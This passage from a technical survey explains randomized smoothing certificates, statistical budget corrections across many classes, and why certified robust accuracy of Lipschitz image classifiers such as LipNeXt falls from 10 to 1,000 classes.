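The noise in each input value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Let p_i(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns class i to a noisy copy of x. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps probabilities to real numbers. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

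The central lemma is that Φ⁻¹(p_i(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every class i. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove a more general version. For ordinary votes, the argument is:

1. Choose a direction and write the noise in that direction as σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The slope of p_i in this direction is 1/σ times the average of z, counting z as 0 whenever the base classifier does not choose class i.
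2. Class i wins a share p_i of the votes. The slope is largest if it wins exactly those with the highest z, which are the ones above −Φ⁻¹(p_i). The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.
3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_i is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i)). Multiplying the two slopes cancels the density and leaves 1/σ.

If we use Φ⁻¹(p_i) as the score of class i, the per-class certificate divides the margin by 1/σ + 1/σ. With A as the most probable class and B as the runner-up, the certified radius is

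(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019. All classes have the same Lipschitz constant, so checking the runner-up is enough, and the formula does not contain the number of classes, K.

The probabilities are also Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.4/σ, but using them directly gives smaller radii. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the per-class certificate based on this constant gives a radius of 1.23σ, while the formula with Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33σ. As p_A approaches 1, the radius from the Φ⁻¹ formula grows without limit, while the per-class radius stays below about 1.25σ.

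### What merging the rivals costs

Many implementations estimate only p_A. All the rivals together have probability 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot be larger than that. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A simplifies the radius to

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This treats all the other classes as one, like a single one-versus-all scorer. It loses nothing with two classes, but with more it certifies a prediction only if p_A is above one half.

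Suppose p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, with the remaining votes spread over other classes. The merged form certifies nothing. Keeping the other classes separate gives a certified radius of 0.25 · (−0.126 + 1.282) = 0.289, about twice the usual test radius of 36/255. With 1,000 classes, even a class with 5% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.365 if the other 999 classes share the remaining 95% equally, because each of them then has less than 0.1%.

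More noise makes such cases more common. A larger σ multiplies the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise and spreads the votes over more classes. Delattre and colleagues compared the two forms on a subset of ImageNet images. At σ = 0.25 the radii were equal. At σ = 0.4 the separate form gave a 26% larger radius, and at σ = 0.5 more than twice the merged one. At σ = 0.6 the merged form certified nothing. (The published radii seem to omit the factor σ/2, because 10,000 samples cannot certify the listed 5.89 at σ = 0.25. This does not affect the ratios.)

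Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, found a smaller difference on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.50 with merged rivals and 0.61 with separate bounds, an increase of 22%.

### The statistical cost of K classes

Nobody can compute the probabilities p_i exactly for a large network, so one has to estimate them by classifying n noisy copies of the input and counting the votes. The counts give a confidence interval, a range that contains the true probability except with a small chance of error. The error budget α, usually 0.001, is the total chance of error for each certificate. A valid radius requires a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B.

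The merged form needs only the lower bound on p_A, so that bound can use the full allowed error probability α. The separate form also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and the class with the second-most votes in the sample may not be the true runner-up. The cautious solution is to bound all K probabilities. If each interval has an error probability of α/K, the chance that at least one fails is at most α, even if the errors depend on one another. This is the Bonferroni correction. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* treats it as the standard method for bounding rival classes separately, and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also divides α this way.

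A smaller error probability α requires a wider interval, but the width grows roughly in proportion to √(log(1/α)/n), so dividing α by 1,000 has a limited effect. The table shows certified radii for σ = 0.5, K = 1,000 and n = 10,000. In one case, class A receives 45% of the votes and the runner-up receives 10%. In the other, A receives every vote.

| Method | Error allowed per interval | Votes 45% and 10% | All votes for A |
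|---|---|---|---|
| Merged rivals | 0.001 | none | 1.60 |
| Separate, budget divided by 2 | 0.0005 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| Separate, budget divided by 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

For the divided vote, bounding 1,000 classes instead of two reduces the certified radius only slightly. The reduction is larger in absolute terms when the vote is unanimous, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1 that a small change in the lower bound on p_A noticeably changes the radius. The merged form is slightly better in that case. A method that adapts to the vote could avoid the disadvantages of both forms.

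### Grouping the unlikely classes

The class partitioning method in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* tries to do this by merging only the classes that receive few votes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and count the votes.
2. Give the most frequent class and the second most frequent class a bucket each, and put all other classes into a shared bucket M.
3. While M has more votes than the second class, move the most frequent class in M into a bucket of its own.
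4. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count the votes in each bucket.
5. Divide α by the number of buckets. Compute a lower bound for the most frequent class and an upper bound for every other bucket, and use the largest upper bound in place of p_B.

The result is valid because no class in M can be more probable than M as a whole. The grouping uses only the first batch of samples and the intervals use the second, so the grouping cannot bias the intervals.

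Suppose five classes get 70, 12, 9, 5 and 4 of the first 100 votes, and the other 995 classes get none. M starts with 18 votes, more than the second class's 12, so the class with 9 votes gets its own bucket. M then has 9 votes, and the procedure stops with four buckets. Each interval has an error probability of 0.00025 instead of 0.000001.

The method usually produced three to five buckets. The paper tested it on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at several noise levels, and reports the results as curves without giving a figure for the average gain. The merged form did better than the full correction when the votes were concentrated on one class, usually at low noise. The full correction did better when high noise spread the votes. Partitioning roughly matched the better of the two in each case, and did better than both in some intermediate cases. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, as expected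 with 1,000 classes instead of ten.

However, the number of buckets can grow if the votes are widely scattered. If the first batch gives 45 votes to one class, 10 to another, and one each to 45 others, the procedure has to move 35 classes out of M and ends with 38 buckets.

### Whether the budget has to depend on K at all

Voráček divides the budget between only two bounds, one for A and one for the rival with the most votes, however many classes there are. He argues that this is enough because the true runner-up is a fixed, though unknown, class, so its own upper bound fails with probability at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high and covers p_B whenever the true runner-up's bound does. How he divided the budget between A and the rival made no significant difference in his experiment.

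*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* calls this two-way split erroneous and points to a counterexample where intervals with too little correction fail at a rate above α. This is a serious concern if all K intervals must be correct at once, or if the same samples also determine which class to certify. In the second case, any of the K classes might be selected by chance, so a bound designed for one fixed class no longer controls the error.

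But a certificate requires neither condition. If a separate first batch selects class A, as in the partitioning method, then A is fixed before the second batch and Voráček's argument holds for any K, so having more classes need not widen the intervals. His radius is then never smaller than the one from partitioning, which divides the budget by at least three and may have to use a merged bucket as the rival.

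### Smoothing a Lipschitz base classifier

The 1/σ lemma holds for any base classifier, but smoothing can give a better bound if the classifier's scores are Lipschitz. A vote for a predicted label has no Lipschitz constant, so Delattre and colleagues instead average continuous scores between 0 and 1 over the noise.

Suppose such a score has a Lipschitz constant L. To rise from 0 to 1 at this rate, it needs a distance of 1/L. If the noise often carries the input beyond this stretch, where the score is flat, the average slope is lower than L. In the worst case the input lies in the middle of the stretch, and the average slope is L times the probability that the noise stays within 1/(2L) on either side:

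L · erf(1 / (2√2 · L · σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. This is never larger than L or than the bound from smoothing alone, 1/(σ√(2π)). The improvement is greatest when those two bounds are equal. The combined bound is then 0.79 · L, which makes the certified radius about 27% larger for the same margin.

They tested a corresponding bound for the whole score vector on a 5-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, choosing σ so that the older smoothing bound equaled the network's own constant. All three columns show the percentage accuracy certified with the joint certificate.

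| Radius | No smoothing | Smoothing, older bound | Smoothing, combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.25 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 39.1 |
| 0.50 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 |

The better constant cannot explain all of the difference between the last two columns. If only the constant had changed, the combined bound should certify as many images at radius 0.25 as the older bound does at about 0.20. But the older bound certified only 32.0% at radius 0.19, well below the combined bound's 39.1% at 0.25, so the two procedures probably differed in some other way. The experiment also omits the usual Φ⁻¹ radius, so it does not show an improvement over standard smoothing.

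A Lipschitz base classifier also reduces the sampling error. The variance of its score under the noise is at most σ²L². With L = 1 and σ = 0.25, this is 0.0625, a quarter of the largest variance a vote can have. A vote can exaggerate small differences. If a score is 0.49 on half the noisy copies and 0.51 on the others, its standard deviation is 0.01, but a vote that records only whether the score is above one half has a standard deviation of 0.5. But votes give larger margins, because they move each noisy copy's whole weight to one class.

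Delattre and colleagues balance these effects by choosing how to convert the base classifier's scores into probabilities for each image. They try votes, softmax and sparsemax at various temperatures on a small first sample, then certify with the one that gives the largest radius. Their confidence intervals are narrower when the observed variance is low. With an existing CIFAR-10 classifier, the method raised certified accuracy from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.

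### A larger radius that is not yet a certificate

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* applies the same idea to the scores Φ⁻¹(p_i). Its theorem replaces 1/σ with a smaller local constant that depends on p_i, the noise level and the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values used in one of its plots, 1/σ is 8.33 and the local constant at p_i = 0.5 is 7.04. Dividing by the smaller constant makes the radius 18% larger. This gain disappears as p_i approaches 1, so the theorem helps most with uncertain predictions.

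Proving a small enough L is difficult. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, a gradient search found a local Lipschitz constant of about 19, while the product of the layer bounds was nearly 10 billion. For LiResNet, whose training controls the product bound, the local constant was 4.8 and the product was 6. With L = 6 and the same σ, the increase at p_i = 0.5 is only 8%.

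In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the new radius brought the certified accuracy curve closer to the accuracy under attack. But these radii are not certificates, because the calculation used estimated constants and evaluated the local constant only at the input. The paper presents the result as a partial explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee. The accuracy under attack may also be too high, because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

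### Compared with a deterministic certificate

Smoothing works with any base classifier, and its constant of 1/σ does not come from multiplying layer bounds. Unlike a certificate from a correct Lipschitz bound for a network, however, a smoothing certificate can be wrong by chance, because it relies on bounds estimated from random noise samples. With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% probability of relying on a wrong estimate, so the expected number of such errors in 10,000 test images is at most ten. If the estimated bounds are correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

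The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. Brau and colleagues point out that this classifier has no explicit formula that a computer can evaluate directly. Even an ordinary prediction therefore requires sampling. In the comparison on the 5-Lipschitz network, certification took 0.9 seconds per image with 10,000 samples and 0.004 seconds without smoothing.

Certification usually uses 100,000 samples per image, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Even if all votes agree, the standard confidence interval limits the certified radius to 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and 3.81σ with 100,000.

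Voráček reduces the computation by sampling only until the answer is clear. He uses confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval would not be valid here, because each repeated check adds another chance of error. One way to build a confidence sequence is to update the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... samples, with an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th update. These probabilities add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues.

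On CIFAR-10, a second kind of confidence sequence needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image had a certified radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. These averages are far below 100,000, but each sample requires an evaluation of the base classifier, whereas a Lipschitz network needs only one evaluation per image.

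## Certified accuracy measured from 10 to 1,000 classes

LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network whose optimizer keeps its matrices orthogonal, has the best deterministic ℓ2 certificates on four standard image datasets at the usual test radius of 36/255. Without extra training data, its certified robust accuracy at this radius is 73.2% with 10 classes and 41.2% with 1,000. The number of classes, K, may explain only part of this fall, because the datasets also differ in image size, amount of training data and how similar their classes are.

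### The best deterministic results

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong network from the year before. The figures come from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, except for the LiResNet row, which comes from the LiResNet paper. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model, a program that produces new pictures resembling the training set.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
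|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | – |
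| CIFAR-100 | 100 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | LiResNet | 2023 | 49M | yes | 46.7% | 33.6% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | BRONet | 2025 | 75M | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | – |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | BRONet | 2025 | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – |
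| ImageNet | 1,000 | BRONet | 2025 | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | no | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

The last two rows describe separate networks, each trained for its own radius. LipNeXt is the latest image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their 2026 tutorial. As of October 2026, no later deterministic method appears to have exceeded its figures.

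Size explains part of LipNeXt's lead. A version with 64M parameters, about as many as BRONet, has a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10, 41.3% on CIFAR-100 and 32.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is 0.6, 1.1 and 3.0 percentage points higher than BRONet. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within 0.5 points of a LipNeXt trained without them that has more than 20 times as many parameters.

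The earlier caveat about LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic applies to all its certificates here.

Certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet has risen unevenly. GloRo reached 22.4% in 2021. SLL and Sandwich, two designs that build the activation function into a 1-Lipschitz layer, later reached 23.2% and 24.7%. In 2023 LiResNet reached 30.6% without generated images. The LipNeXt paper lists only 26.2% for a larger LiResNet, a figure it takes from Lai and colleagues, so LipNeXt's improvement over LiResNet is 4.4 or 8.8 points, depending on which LiResNet figure is used.

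Some of the earlier progress also came from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, an SLL network with 236M parameters reached 65.8% certified accuracy, close to LiResNet's 66.9%. When Hu and colleagues used SLL layers in LiResNet's much smaller architecture, certified accuracy dropped to 59.5%.

### How LipNeXt works

As in LiResNet, a first layer turns the image into a grid of positions, each with a vector of channel values. LipNeXt then applies a series of identical blocks, usually 32. Each block has five steps:

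1. Add a learned number to each position, which marks where in the image the values came from.
2. Multiply the vector at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which reverses the mixing from step 2, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
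5. Replace three quarters of the channel values with their absolute values.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs. The fifth cannot increase it, because |a| and |b| are never further apart than a and b. After the last block, a pooling layer, also 1-Lipschitz, replaces each channel's values across the grid with the square root of the sum of their squares. Training uses EMMA, the loss that raises the scores of all rival classes.

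Absolute values, combined with rotations, can sort a pair of values as GroupSort does. Rotating the pair (2, 5) by 45° gives (−3, 7)/√2. Taking absolute values gives (3, 7)/√2, and rotating back gives (5, 2), the original pair with the larger value first. The orthogonal matrices in LipNeXt can perform these rotations.

The blocks combine information from different parts of the image only through the shifts. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they shifted all the channels, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

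To test how the design scales, they trained networks of different sizes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. The networks in this table all have 32 blocks:

| Channels | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
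| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified robust accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding blocks helped less. With 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 blocks raised certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.9%, and 128 blocks gave 26.8%. With one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, but accuracy ranged only from 28.6% to 30.0% across models with 8 to 128 blocks. Hu and colleagues' claim that the gains do not saturate with model size therefore fits their results for width better than those for depth.

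### From 400 to 1,000 classes

Hu and colleagues also trained the one-billion-parameter network with 32 blocks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes for radius 1. This allows a comparison in which the architecture, the radius and the image size are all the same:

| Classes | Accuracy | Certified at 1 | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |

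Certified robust accuracy fell by 8.9 points and ordinary accuracy by 11.5. A lack of training data probably doesn't explain the fall, because the number of images per class stayed about the same and the total grew about 2.5-fold. However, the comparison uses a single random subset and includes no ordinary network. Some of the fall would occur without any robustness requirement, since a classifier with 1,000 classes has more ways to be wrong.

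In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues put the 1,000 ImageNet classes in random order and took the first 100, the first 200 and so on up to all 1,000. On each subset, they trained one LiResNet for certification at radius 1 and another with ordinary cross-entropy. Between 100 and 1,000 classes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by about 10 points, while the robust network's accuracy and certified robust accuracy each fell by about 30.

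This is the most direct evidence that adding classes lowers accuracy more under certified training than under ordinary training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network has to keep all regions with different labels at least 2ε apart, which becomes harder as the number of boundaries grows.

The drop may depend on the size of the network. The LipNeXt paper lists a certified robust accuracy of 14.2% for a LiResNet with 1,000 classes at radius 1, compared with 21.1% for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt. A small network may have enough capacity for 100 classes but not for 1,000, and if so, part of the 30-point drop comes from keeping the architecture fixed. Repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes would show how large that part is.

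### Compared with smoothing at radius 1

Radius 1 is a common test radius for randomized smoothing on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge in the LiResNet paper that smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy there. Neither that paper nor the LipNeXt paper gives smoothing figures to compare with LipNeXt's 22.4%, so they don't show how large the gap is.

The two kinds of result also come from test sets of different sizes. Smoothing takes so many evaluations per image that studies usually certify only 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from the choice of images alone. LiResNet certified all 50,000 in less than a minute, and with that many images the standard error is about 0.2 points.

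### The same radius on images of different sizes

CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64, and these networks take ImageNet images at 224 by 224. A radius of 36/255 is therefore a much weaker requirement on ImageNet. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step on CIFAR but only 0.09 of a step on ImageNet.

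The certified radius scales with the image's side length, as with the enlarged CIFAR-10 images discussed earlier. If a classifier first averages each 7-by-7 block of pixels to turn a 224-by-224 image into a 32-by-32 one, a certified radius of 36/255 on the small image becomes 252/255, or 0.99, on the large one. By this measure, 36/255 on CIFAR corresponds to about 1 on ImageNet and 72/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

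The next table shows the share of LipNeXt's correct predictions that are certified, first at 36/255 and then at these scaled radii. None of the networks was trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Classes | Certified share at 36/255 | Scaled radius | Certified share at scaled radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86% | 36/255 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77% | 36/255 | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 77% | 72/255 | 57% |
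| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72% | 1 | 55% |

From 10 to 1,000 classes, the share falls by 14 points at a fixed radius and by 31 points at the scaled radii. The usual comparison at 36/255 therefore makes certification on datasets with many classes look easier than it is. The Tiny-ImageNet figure could probably be higher, because the same network was also used for the results at 36/255, whereas ImageNet has a separate network for radius 1.

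Other differences between the datasets have little to do with robustness. At any radius, a classifier that always predicts the same class has a certified robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. ImageNet also contains mislabelled images and pictures of several objects with only one accepted label. Hu and colleagues point out that such labels make it harder to learn a robust classifier.

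Certified accuracy can differ widely even between datasets with the same number of classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten, but the formally verified certifier discussed earlier certified 95.74% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, while LipNeXt certified 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at less than half that radius.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are easier to compare because both have 50,000 training images of the same size. The 256M-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, has a certified robust accuracy 29.1 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

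Most of this difference comes from images that the network gets wrong even without a perturbation. If it certified the same share of its correct predictions on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, its certified robust accuracy would be 49.4% instead of 44.1%. The lower share therefore accounts for about 5 of the 29 points, and lower ordinary accuracy accounts for the other 24. Training for robustness may still cause some of that 24-point loss, because training for large margins also reduces ordinary accuracy.

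CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured the effect of the amount of data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They made more passes through the smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points.

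A tenfold reduction is 3.3 halvings, so at this rate it would lower certified accuracy by about 17 points. Having fewer images per class could therefore explain more than half of the 29-point difference, but it explains none of it if only the total number of images matters, because the totals are equal. The actual effect may lie in between, since the network can also learn features from images of one class that are useful for others. Prach and Lampert's rate comes from CIFAR-10 and different networks, so even the upper estimate is rough.

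The rate also cannot stay constant as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert found that certified robust accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It starts near chance, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images, and flattens as it approaches 100%. On CIFAR-100 the curve was almost flat for small training sets, and on MNIST it flattened at the top.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

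Prach and Lampert also prove that too little training data can ruin robustness even with only two classes. Suppose there are 1,024 training examples, each with 17 coordinates. The first 16 coordinates are each 1 or −1, chosen at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last coordinate and be correct every time. A robust classifier has to learn the label from the other 16 coordinates, because a tiny perturbation can set the last one to zero. Those 16 have 65,536 possible combinations of values. The training set contains at most 1.6% of them, and no method can do better than chance on the rest. Averaged over all possible labelling functions, robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

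They found a milder version of this in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 directions together contain only about 2% of the variance. Given only these directions, an ordinary network still reached 85% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached just 9% certified accuracy. Small perturbations can erase these details, so a robust classifier has to rely on larger patterns, which may take more examples to learn.

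When the share of correct predictions that are certified is low, the cause may therefore be too many classes or too few training examples of the features that survive a perturbation.

Limited capacity is another possible cause. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) that the best Lipschitz networks tend to underfit, meaning they cannot fit even their training data well. Prach and Lampert disagree for CIFAR-10. After 3,000 passes through the training data without data augmentation, one of their 1-Lipschitz networks had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images.

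The LipNeXt results suggest that the effect of enlarging the network depends on the dataset. On the smaller datasets, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified robust accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On ImageNet, both accuracies still rose when the network grew from one to two billion parameters.

### What generated images add

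Generated images partly make up for the lack of data. Hu and colleagues trained diffusion models on each of three datasets and produced one million labelled images per dataset. Adding these images raised LiResNet's certified robust accuracy by 3.2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 3.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

Adding one million generated images makes the CIFAR-10 training set 21 times as large, which is 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, real images might have added about 22 points. Prach and Lampert observed that the gains from generated images eventually shrink if the network stays the same size, and they suspect the images' lower quality also reduces the gains.

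The gains are larger with newer networks and better images. Hu, Leino and colleagues combined filtered generated images with large additional layers and improved on the previous best results by up to 8.5 points. The 256M-parameter LipNeXt used their images:

| Dataset | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
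| CIFAR-10 | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 82% |

The difference in certified robust accuracy between the two datasets fell only slightly, from 29.1 to 28.0 percentage points. The amount of data per class could still be a cause. When both datasets receive the same number of generated images, as in the LiResNet experiment, each CIFAR-100 class gets only a tenth as many as each class in the other dataset.

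Generated images can also bring in information from outside the dataset. Prach and Lampert note that the model used to filter the improved CIFAR-10 images was trained on 940 million images. Results with these images therefore measure more than what a network can learn from CIFAR-10 alone.

### Isolating the number of classes

The total number of training images is K times the number per class, so adding classes must change the total, the number per class, or both. The ImageNet experiments keep the number per class roughly fixed, while *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* fixes the total.

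That study, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), trained nine classifiers with different numbers of classes on 10,000 images each, divided equally among the classes. It then attacked them with a single gradient step. Classifiers with more classes were easier to fool, even when the total number of images was allowed to grow. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) added classes one at a time on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and found a similar but noisier trend.

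Qian and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of K, because merging CIFAR-10 classes changes the labels but not the images. Their networks with fewer labels were harder to fool. But all three studies measured resistance to attacks, so they do not show how K affects certificates.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the number of classes to have some effect. It proves an upper bound on robustness that becomes stricter as the number of equally likely classes grows. The bound limits the true distance to the decision boundary, so no certificate can exceed it. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not determine how much robustness a particular image classifier loses.

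No published experiment appears to vary K alone and measure certified robust accuracy. One could do so with ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images for most classes. To test the role of data, one would train the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on three sets:

- 100 classes with 1,300 images each;
- 1,000 classes with 1,300 images each;
- 1,000 classes with 130 images each.

Comparing the 100-class network with each of the others would show the effect of more classes, once with equal data per class and once with equal total data. Training ordinary networks on the same datasets would show how much of each drop in accuracy occurs without certification.

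To separate the effect of K from the effect of class similarity, one could keep all the images and merge the 1,000 labels into 100 groups of ten. One would train one network on groups of similar classes, which removes many of the hardest boundaries, such as those between dog breeds, and another on random groups, which keeps most of them. Both networks would have 100 outputs and the same training images, so a difference in their certified accuracy would come from the boundaries that remain.

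The randomly grouped network could then be compared with one trained on all 1,000 labels. As in Qian and colleagues' experiment, a certificate for the 1,000-class network would only have to rule out a change in prediction to a class in another group. Both networks would then face the same task on the same images, and the remaining difference would show how much training with 1,000 labels instead of 100 lowers certified accuracy.
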